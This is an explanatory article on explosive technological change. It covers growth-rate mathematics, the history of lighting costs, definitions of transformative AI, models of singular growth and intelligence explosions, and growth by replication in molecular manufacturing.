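# Explosive technological change: what the term means, whether it happens, and how to describe the speed of change

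## What is measured when technology is said to change fast

Explosive technological change is a loose name for the idea that a new technology could transform the economy or society far faster than earlier inventions did. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that the world economy has grown about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. People who predict explosive change expect a much faster pace, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

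The two technologies that come up most often are molecular manufacturing and advanced AI. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products using machines that place molecules under programmed control. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, and much of the interest in it comes from the idea that its machines could make copies of themselves. Advanced AI means software that can do a large share of the mental work people now do, including scientific research. AI systems are already widely used, so the dispute about AI is over how far their abilities will go and how much economic growth will follow.

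### Quantity, time unit and baseline

The claim "technology is changing fast" is true or false only once the speaker specifies a quantity, a unit of time and a baseline. The quantity is whatever changes, such as the brightness of the best lamp or the number of homes with electricity. The unit of time matters because 30% a year and 30% a decade are very different rates. The speaker compares the change with a baseline, which can be the starting level, the earlier trend or the pace of something else.

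The early growth of electric power looks fast or slow depending on the baseline. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in September 1882, on Pearl Street in New York. The station began with 59 customers and had more than 500 by 1884, so the number nearly tripled each year. That growth was very fast relative to the station's starting point, but the customers were still a tiny fraction of the country's households. By 1907, only 8% of households had electricity, according to *The System Builders*, a set of history course slides.

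Growth can also be correctly described as either constant or accelerating, depending on the quantity measured. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. But over the last 10,000 years, the growth of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, has sped up greatly.

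### Level, growth rate and acceleration

The level of a quantity is how much of it there is at a given date. Its growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, such as 3% a year. Growth accelerates when the growth rate itself rises.

That last word causes confusion because a quantity with a constant growth rate still adds more each year than the year before. An economy of size 100 that grows at 5% adds 5 in the first year. When it reaches 200, it adds 10 a year, though its growth rate is still 5%. Mathematicians call growth at a constant percentage rate exponential, even when it is slow, as in a savings account that earns 1% interest. In everyday speech, people often use the word for anything fast.

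Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that grows at a rate g multiplies by 1 + g in each period, and so by (1 + g)^T after T periods. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage. It works well at 2%, where it gives 35 years, but at 100% it gives 0.7 years when the right answer is plainly one.

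| Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Level after 15 years (start = 1) | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 | 349 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 | 142 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 26 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 | 10 |

An economy that grows 2% a year will be about a third larger by the time a child born today turns 15. At 30% a year, it would be 51 times its original size, an increase that takes roughly 200 years at 2%.

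How fast such growth looks depends on the graph. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and any exponential curve drawn over a long enough period seems to lie flat and then turn sharply upwards. The bend is an effect of the drawing, because if the graph ended fifty years earlier and were rescaled to fill the page, the bend would also move fifty years earlier. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant rate then makes a straight line, and a higher rate makes a steeper one. A line that curves upwards here does show acceleration, and a sudden step shows a jump in level. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) plots world output and the capacity to make war over about four thousand years on logarithmic scales. Both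 lines steepen abruptly at the industrial revolution, which is good evidence of a real change in growth rates, since steady exponential growth could not produce that shape.

### Five quantities, and the case of light

When people ask how fast a technology is changing, they may mean the best capability anyone has achieved, the cost of a given capability, the number of users, economic output, or the effects on daily life and on who holds power. Artificial light is a convenient case because its output can be measured throughout its history in the same unit, the lumen, which measures visible light. A candle gives off about 13 lumens.

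A technology's best capability is demonstrated before it comes into common use. An open fire yields 0.00235 lumens per watt, a figure from the Yale economist William Nordhaus that appears in HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now*. In 2010 laboratories demonstrated LEDs at 200 lumens per watt, according to *R&D Challenges*, a US Department of Energy page. That year the best commercial LED components reached 132, a good LED replacement lamp about 62, and the ordinary incandescent bulb about 13. The best laboratory LEDs were thus about 15 times as efficient as the bulb in most people's ceilings, and a claim about "lighting in 2010" could refer to either.

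Cost changes at its own rate. A million lumen-hours (a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour) cost around £34,000 in Britain in the early 14th century and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices, according to Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700*. The price of light depended on the efficiency of the lamp as well as the price of energy. Electricity at first cost five times as much as gas, but electric lamps were ten times as efficient, so electric light was cheaper, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. Much of the gain came from switching to new kinds of lighting. Candles improved from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, while the moves from candles to gas and from gas to electricity each brought roughly a tenfold improvement.

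The number of users rose later and followed a different curve. *The System Builders* puts the share of households with electricity at 8% in 1907, 16% in 1912 and 34.7% in 1920. In 1940, when the American census first asked about lighting, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric lights. The share had doubled between 1907 and 1912, but it could not double from its 1940 level because a share cannot pass 100%. For the same reason, the growth rate of any successful technology's share of users will fall.

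It helps to take all the figures for economic output from one source. *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) compiles estimates for the United Kingdom at fifty-year intervals from 1700. The yearly rates and doubling times below are calculated from its values for 1900 and 2000.

| United Kingdom | 1900 | 2000 | Change | Average per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
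| Lumens per watt, average of lamps in use | 0.76 | 53 | 70 times higher | +4.3% | 16 years |
| Cost of a million lumen-hours, 2005 dollars | 520 | 2.1 | about 250 times lower | −5.4% | 13 years |
| Light used per person per year, million lumen-hours | 0.27 | 46 | about 170 times higher | +5.3% | 13 years |
| GDP per person, 2005 dollars | 6,693 | 30,037 | 4.5 times higher | +1.5% | 46 years |

Lamps improved radically while incomes grew at an ordinary rate, partly because light is a small part of the economy. Scientific American's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost* reports that people have spent about 0.7% of GDP on light for 300 years, because they used more as it became cheaper. Price indexes also hide some of the improvement. They track the price of candles, then of gas, then of bulbs, and tend to miss that each new product gives far more light for the money. Nordhaus (1994), in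 *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, compared a conventional index with the true price of a unit of light and found that the index had overstated the growth of the price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the 19th century. He infers that growth in wages and output generally may be understated too. The evidence from lighting gives limited support for that inference, since few other goods have improved as much as lamps, but it does show that flat GDP figures are weak evidence that a technology has stood still.

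Century-long averages also hide changes in the growth rate. Tsao and colleagues estimate that the light obtained per watt grew by about 0.2% a year in the first half of the 18th century and 0.4% in the second half. It then grew by 3% a year from 1800 to 1850, 0.9% from 1850 to 1900, 5.6% from 1900 to 1950 and 3.1% from 1950 to 2000. Growth accelerated overall, but it slowed in the second half of both the 19th and 20th centuries.

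The older numbers are rough. *Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) estimates that light use per head rose 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000. The table of Tsao and colleagues implies a rise nearer 17,000-fold, even though its historical entries build on Fouquet and Pearson's work. Their figures for income growth are closer, at 15-fold and about 12-fold. In both works, light use rose most, its cost fell by a factor of thousands, and income changed far less than either.

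Effects on daily life have no natural unit, though working time comes close. In the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Tim Harford describes how the household of Harvard's president spent two days in May 1743 making 78 pounds of tallow candles and had none left six months later. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would give as much light as a modern bulb does in 54 minutes. By 1900 the pay for sixty hours of labour bought ten days of continuous light from an Edison bulb, by 1920 more than five months, and by 1990 ten years. Being able to read or work after sunset at all made a great difference to people, and being able to light the hall as well made a smaller one, so daily life probably did not change in proportion to the amount of light an hour's work could buy.

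Nuclear weapons are a better example than lighting of a technology that changed political power, and their effect on it would not have shown up in GDP. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that these weapons permanently changed the calculations of great powers without spreading through the economy as electricity did.

### Transformative technology

A transformative technology is one that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The phrase owes much to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" either revolution. Others have used the term more loosely. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and consultants often use "transform" to describe new software.

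Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that these definitions don't specify how much change is enough, and they propose a graded scale. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example, because doing away with it today would very likely kill a great many people. Changes on the scale differ in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and extremity (how large they are for their time).

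AI is *narrowly transformative* on this scale if it could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is *transformative* if the change is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign would be a general rise in productivity. It is *radically transformative* if the change is also extreme enough to show up in the basic measures of human welfare and progress, or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent. Only this level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so only it meets Karnofsky's definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that no single invention has clearly reached this level. Historically, it took clusters of technologies along with other changes in society.

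The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) instead defines AI as transformative if it transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. This is easier to check than the historical comparison, but the two definitions could give different results. Machines could take over half of today's tasks while people moved on to new ones, much as most farm work disappeared in rich countries, and it would then be debatable whether a second industrial revolution had taken place.

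None of these definitions includes a rate or a deadline. The industrial revolution in Britain lasted about a century, from the mid-1700s to the mid-1800s, and farming took thousands of years to spread around the world.

### What "explosive" may claim

A technology can therefore be both transformative and slow. Calling it explosive adds a claim about time, and writers use the word to make at least five such claims.

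Some writers mean that a quantity has a high growth rate. It grows by a large percentage each year, and that percentage may stay the same for decades. Davidson, for example, calls growth explosive when gross world product (GWP) rises by more than 30% a year.

Others mean that growth is speeding up, even if it is still slow. In the 18th century, the growth rate for British lamps rose from 0.2% to 0.4% a year, which is acceleration, though people at the time would not have called it an explosion.

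A stronger claim is that growth follows a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Suppose an economy doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on. The doubling times add up to twenty years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that period. No real economy can become infinite, so people who use such a model expect it to hold only up to some point before that date.

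"Explosive" can also describe a jump, a single advance far above the earlier trend. One can measure a jump in years of ordinary progress. For example, a new lamp is a fifty-year jump if it has the efficiency that the trend predicted for fifty years later. Progress may then continue at its old rate.

Finally, the word may refer to a short transition from one state of the world to another, regardless of the growth rate before and after. World growth might take two years to climb from 3% to 30% a year, or it might take a century. The final rate would be the same, but in the first case a government elected before the change would still be in office when it was complete.

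## Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Many mathematical models of explosive growth start from one equation, which ties the speed at which a quantity grows to its present size:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the growing quantity, such as a country's output or the ability of an AI system, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the gain depends on A, because doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^r. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A increases, the growth rate falls if r < 1, stays the same if r = 1 and rises if r > 1.

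### What the exponent does

If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year and rises in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, A gains more each year than the year before, but its growth rate falls, so any exponential eventually overtakes it. For example, if r is ½, A grows with the square of time. If r is 1, the growth rate is the constant k, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A follows a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The vertical line at that date is an asymptote, and mathematicians say the curve has a singularity there.

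In the table, A starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year in every column (k = 0.02).

| Year | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With r = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The growth rate is 4% in year 25 and 100% in year 49. After ten years, though, the curves for r = 1 and r = 2 are only about 2% apart, too little to detect in rough data. The most famous curve of this kind is the hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the hyperbola's asymptote falls on 13 November 2026.

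For any r above 1, the date of the asymptote is

t* = 1 / ((r − 1) k A₀^(r−1))

where A₀ is the starting value. An exponent of 1.1 would put it 500 years away in this example, and 1.01 would put it 5,000 years away. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through such cases and noted that the singularity recedes as r approaches 1 but vanishes only at exactly 1.

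Simple assumptions can produce an exponent of 2. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by some factor, so that speed V is the exponential of knowledge W. If a constant number of people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power. If computers instead produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and so dV/dt = V², the case r = 2. Moravec thought his first assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that much weaker versions still led to a singularity, but that growth became exponential when speed rose only in proportion to knowledge.

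### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the power-law equation, all growth that is faster than exponential also has a vertical asymptote. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is specific to the power-law equation. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A), which gives dA/dt = f(A), and asks which functions make the curve reach infinity in finite time.

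The time A needs to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, meaning it is finite, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = 0.02A², the integral is 50, as in the table. For f(A) = 0.02A, the time to reach a level A is 50 ln A, so each doubling takes another 35 years and the total time has no limit. The function f must also stay above zero, since growth stops wherever f reaches zero.

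Super-exponential growth requires only that the growth rate f(A)/A rise past every fixed level as A increases. The function f(A) = A log A meets this requirement, because its growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A never reaches infinity at a finite date. It grows as a double exponential, which is an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

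Moravec's version of the function, A(1 + log A), can start from A = 1. With k = 0.02, A reaches 5.6 in year 50, about 600 in year 100 and nearly 200 million in year 150. Super-exponential growth can be slow for a long time. In this example, the growth rate passes 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, only after about 130 years.

Moravec noticed that squaring the logarithm brings the asymptote back. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) instead gives a triple exponential, which has no asymptote. Growth rates that produce super-exponential but not singular growth therefore lie in a narrow band between A and any higher power of A. Ord gives an example that falls within it. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord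 concedes that small obstacles, such as researchers duplicating one another's work, could easily push growth out of the band. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made much the same argument in 2003. Although he is often associated with the idea of a technological singularity, he thought a mathematical one unlikely because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Some writers use "hyperbolic" for all growth that ends in a vertical asymptote. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, states that only hyperbolic growth leads to a singularity. This is true when f is a power law, but not in general. Near the asymptote, A grows faster than any hyperbola if f(A) = A(log A)², and more slowly than any hyperbola if f(A) = e^A, yet it reaches infinity in finite time in both cases. Ord uses "singular growth" for all growth that does so.

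### Feedback takes time

In a differential equation, every gain in A speeds up the next one immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, and the howl builds up in steps that are usually too short to hear. When an AI system helps design its successor, research speeds up further only once the successor is ready, which may take months or years.

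Suppose the r = 2 example runs in yearly steps, so that each year's gain is 0.02 times the square of A at the start of that year. A would be about 18 in year 50, about 575 in year 55 and a 37-digit number in year 60. It would never become infinite, because there are only finitely many steps before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same argument applies to every function f, however steep.

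Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution*, found the same contrast in models of invention, including one in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones. A stock of M elements has 2^M − 1 possible combinations, and a fixed fraction of them succeeds in each period. The continuous version of this model reaches infinity at a finite date, while the discrete version does not. Bellina and colleagues conclude that predictions based on the asymptote need great care, since real systems are discrete and finite. Their work supports Ord's mathematics, but it does not show that real growth happens in fixed steps, since births, for example, occur all year round.

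A fixed delay also rules out an asymptote when growth is continuous rather than in steps. Ord considers growth that depends on the value of A a fixed time T earlier, so that dA/dt = f(A(t − T)). During any period of length T, the speed of growth depends only on values from the previous period, which are all finite.

Ord uses *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, to mean the time a feedback loop takes to go round once. The idea had come up earlier in a forum post, *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability), which argued that comparing self-improving AI to a chain reaction gives little insight into the time scale, because neutrons have such a short generation time.

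Ord works out how quickly the generation time must shrink for growth to be singular. If it can never fall below some minimum, however small, growth is not singular. Even if the generation time approaches zero, growth may not be singular. Suppose the first loop takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on. The first ten years contain about 12,000 loops, and the first twenty contain about 270 million. The total time grows without limit, so only finitely many loops happen before any date. If each loop instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops fit into two years.

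Ord names this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He adds a boundlessness condition, which is that A must eventually pass every finite level if the loops continue for ever. His singularity theorem combines them. Write T_n for the length of the nth loop and ΔA_n for the amount that loop adds to A. Then growth is singular if and only if

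T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

The proof has three cases. If the loop times have no finite total, only finitely many gains occur before any date, so A is finite at every date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays bounded. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, A passes every level before that total time has elapsed. Gains of 1 per loop are enough, as long as the loops shorten quickly enough for their times to have a finite total.

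A model by one of the founders of AI research, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, shows how generation times could shrink in this way. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years thanks to a human community of computer scientists. Once machines of equal ability matched that community in number, he argued, progress would be twice as fast and the cost would halve in two years. He turned the idea into a pair of equations. In one, the size of the community, c, grows with spending and with the computing power that a dollar buys. In the other, the growth rate of that computing power is proportional to c. Together they give

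dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where a is about 0.17 and R is the yearly spending, as a fraction of the initial cost of machines equal to the whole human community. The c² term makes this close to the r = 2 case. With R = 0.1, Solomonoff put the infinity 11 years away.

Ord retells the argument with simpler numbers. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long because the artificial researchers then think twice as fast, so speed would become infinite after four years. For this to happen, the whole process of research and production must speed up along with the computers, and Ord doubts that makers could bring out each new generation of chips so quickly. The research organisation Forethought judges in *three types of intelligence explosion* that such delays are shortest in the AI software feedback loop, where the main delay is training new models, and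 longest in the chip production loop, where companies must build new factories.

Generation time, which is how long one loop takes, is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is how long A takes to double. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If each loop takes a year but the factor by which it multiplies A grows without limit, the doubling time shrinks towards zero and growth is super-exponential. It isn't singular, because all of a year's doublings happen together at the end of one loop, so none of them can speed up the others.

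### Why rising growth rates do not show an asymptote

Suppose a measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, Ord calculates that A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Compounding the monthly percentages, A would increase by a factor of 310 in the first year and about 80 million over two years. Yet anyone who assumed the power-law equation would have to conclude from the same three months of data that r is above 1 and that an asymptote lies ahead.

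In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the growth rate at time t is 1/((r − 1)(t* − t)), so its reciprocal falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the asymptote. Monthly rates of 10%, 15% and 30% fit this pattern, with reciprocals of 10, 6.7 and 3.3, and the asymptote would be one month after the last of them. Rates of 10%, 20% and 30% don't fit, because their reciprocals of 10, 5 and 3.3 fall by a smaller amount each month.

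Even a perfect fit to past data would not settle whether growth is singular, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and data cover only the levels A has already reached. Growth that looks hyperbolic today could slow to an exponential next year, and slower growth could turn singular later. Ord treats a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for singular growth and a measured r below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether r has been changing, and at how far and how fast the generation time can fall. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

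Noise in the data makes the problem worse, because existing measurements of AI ability are rough and small changes in f near the borderline completely change the long-run behaviour. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* therefore adds randomness to the hyperbolic equation. The ordinary version gives a single date for the asymptote but doesn't show how uncertain that date is, or how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

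### Dependence on the measure

Whether growth is exponential can also depend on the choice of scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength rise by a third each year, which is exponential growth. Both describe the same improvement, because a lead in Elo points is proportional to the logarithm of the odds.

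The choice of scale affects a common argument against an intelligence explosion. The forum post *summary against the singularity hypothesis*, which covers the philosopher David Thorstad's case, reports that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and the post concludes that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. The gains in chess are linear because the rating scale is logarithmic, and they would be exponential on a different scale. The argument is stronger where the unit matters in itself, as an extra day of reliable weather forecasts does. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so mathematics alone cannot settle which scale to use.

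Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth, as it does with a double exponential. It cannot remove an asymptote, because log A goes to infinity on the same date as A. Ord therefore regards singular growth as a more robust category than super-exponential growth. People who disagree about whether to measure A or log A will still agree about whether the growth is singular.

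The agreement breaks down when one measure has a maximum and the other does not. Suppose a machine fails four times in every 1,000 hours of use, and engineers remove one of those failures each year. The mean time between failures is 250 hours at first, then 333, 500 and 1,000, and in the fourth year it becomes infinite. The infinity means only that the machine no longer fails. Physicists use the term *coordinate singularity* for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 had one at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it.

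Ord argues that the same problem affects a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete reliably enough, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task at any length, but it might still lack abilities that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

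### Limits on real growth

No real quantity becomes infinite. Solomonoff accepted this, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations break down. People who build singular models defend them as descriptions of a limited range, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

The r = 2 example shows how good such a description can be. A reaches 1,000 just 18 days before the asymptote. If growth stopped abruptly there, the hyperbola would have been right for almost fifty years, as A rose a thousandfold, while the exponential would have predicted less than a threefold rise. If growth stopped at 2, however, the hyperbola would have been barely more useful than the exponential. The defence therefore works only if the limit is far above the starting point, and the growth equation does not determine where the limit is.

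Intelligence may have several limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may fall short of the best possible program. Training data may lack information about some subjects. Ord stresses that an intelligence explosion could stop at any of these limits, or earlier because of a flaw in the AI that started it, so it need not end anywhere near omniscience.

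A limit on generation time could take effect long before a limit on intelligence. Ord notes that some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing the next kind of chip-making equipment can take decades. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if the slower parts stay the same.

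A numerical example shows what a minimum generation time would do. Suppose each loop raises A by 10%, the first loop takes a year, and each later loop takes 10% less time than the one before. The times add up to ten years, so growth is singular. Now suppose that no loop can take less than a week. The first 38 loops are unaffected and raise A from 1 to about 37 in 9.8 years. From then on, A grows by 10% a week, or by a factor of about 140 a year. At the end of the tenth year, A is roughly 90 rather than infinite.

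Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to pass through similar phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, which makes growth super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off near a ceiling. This sequence assumes that each loop improves A by a constant percentage. If each loop adds a constant amount instead, growth at the minimum generation time is linear.

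Ord's paper appeared in August 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but he acknowledges one serious weakness. His categories describe what happens as A or time goes to infinity, and real processes stop before that. Two of his examples show that the categories may indicate little about speed. In one, which is not singular, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes a 620-digit number in just over two years. In the other, which is singular, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The asymptote is about 100 years away, and A is still only about 460 one year before it.

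The model also has a single feedback loop, whereas AI research has many that overlap and run at different speeds. Ord thinks the slow loops would hold back the fast ones, which is plausible, but this is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. He also does not find it reassuring that singular growth is hard to achieve. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

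## Molecular manufacturing and factories that build factories

In molecular manufacturing, the feedback loop consists of factories building more factories. If every factory makes a copy of itself in a fixed time, the amount of machinery doubles each time they do. The speed of growth would depend on how long a copy takes and whether everything else the factories need can grow at the same pace.

### From assemblers to nanofactories

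In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman spoke of "a billion tiny factories" and asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay in a Dartmouth student journal, traces the field to that lecture. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986). It describes assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would bond atoms together under programmed control and could build more assemblers. The book also introduced the "gray goo" scenario, in which replicators that feed on their surroundings escape and multiply across the globe.

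Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) made the first technical case that machinery for molecular manufacturing could work. Much of the machinery it describes stays in place on production lines, as in an ordinary factory. Later designers have concentrated on the nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough to sit on a desktop. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it would take in electricity and simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas or acetylene, and make large objects with every atom in its intended place. The products and the factory's own parts would be made of diamondoid, meaning diamond and other stiff solids with a dense network of strong bonds.

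Manufacturing would start with mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force to form chemical bonds. A tool tip would carry one or a few atoms to the workpiece, press them into place, withdraw and reload. Other devices would then assemble the finished parts into motors, gear trains and computers. Because a single tip handles so little matter, millions of production lines would have to run in parallel.

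*Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005), written for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, divides the work into milestones. Basic molecular manufacturing means assembling molecules precisely under digital control, which Phoenix thought laboratories had almost achieved. Exponential manufacturing means that these systems can build more usable systems of their own kind. Integrated manufacturing means that they can combine their tiny outputs into large products. Phoenix calculated that even a deliberately primitive nanofactory might build one twice its size in less than a day.

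### Why the tools have to build tools

Scientists can already move single atoms, but atoms are so light that moving them one at a time produces almost nothing. Phoenix takes the example of a scanning probe microscope, an instrument that examines or alters a surface with a very fine tip. A typical one weighs 2 kg and might carry out ten operations a second. If each operation deposits a carbon atom with a mass of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, the time the microscope needs to make its own mass is

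2 / (10 × 2 × 10⁻²⁶) = 10²⁵ seconds

This is about 300 million billion years, or more than 20 million times the age of the universe. Phoenix's text gives 10²⁶ seconds, which is ten times longer than these inputs imply.

A smaller tool does far better. Its mass falls with the cube of its length, so a tool a tenth as long weighs a thousandth as much. It also works about ten times as fast, because its parts have less far to travel. Together these effects make it 10,000 times quicker at producing its own mass. Shrinking the 10 cm microscope a millionfold, to 100 nanometres, therefore gains a factor of 10²⁴ and cuts the time to 10 seconds. (Phoenix's figure of 100 seconds repeats the earlier slip.)

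Such a tool would have to perform ten million operations a second, about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes. Phoenix does not depend on that speed and considers even 10,000 seconds per doubling good enough. An inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink. The 100-nanometre tool would weigh 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Turning one tool into a kilogram of them would take 59 doublings, or about a week at 10,000 seconds each, if every copy received power, feedstock and instructions.

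From there, another 30 doublings would turn 1 kg of machinery into a million tonnes, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

| Doubling time | 1 kg to 1,000 tonnes (20 doublings) | 1 kg to a million tonnes (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| One day | 20 days | 30 days |
| One month | 20 months | 2.5 years |
| One year | 20 years | 30 years |

Without replication, a kilogram of machinery that made a kilogram of goods a day would take 2.7 million years to produce a million tonnes. Phoenix therefore treats exponential manufacturing as a separate milestone, even though its chemistry may be no harder than that of basic manufacturing.

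### Two formulas for replication

The time a machine takes to build another, written τ, does not fully determine how fast the population grows. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare several ways of organising the work. If a copy is useless until it is complete and then starts building at once, one machine grows after a time t into

2^(t/τ)

machines. If every part of the copy starts contributing as soon as it exists, the number is

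e^(t/τ)

where e is about 2.718. To get from one formula to the other, divide the building time into k equal segments and let the parts from each segment start work when it ends. The productive machinery then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/k in each segment, and by (1 + 1/k)^k over the whole cycle. With one segment the factor is 2, with two it is 2.25, with four it is 2.44, and as the segments become ever shorter it approaches e. Compound interest works in the same way, with a 100% rate paid once a year in the first case and continuously in the second.

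After 20 cycles, the first formula gives about a million machines and the second about 485 million. Both describe exponential growth, but putting parts to work early has the same effect as shortening the doubling time from τ to 0.69τ. Growing from 1 kg to a million tonnes then takes about 21 cycles instead of 30. Delays lengthen the doubling time. If each new machine needs a full cycle to mature before it can build, as in Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, 20 cycles yield only about 10,000 machines.

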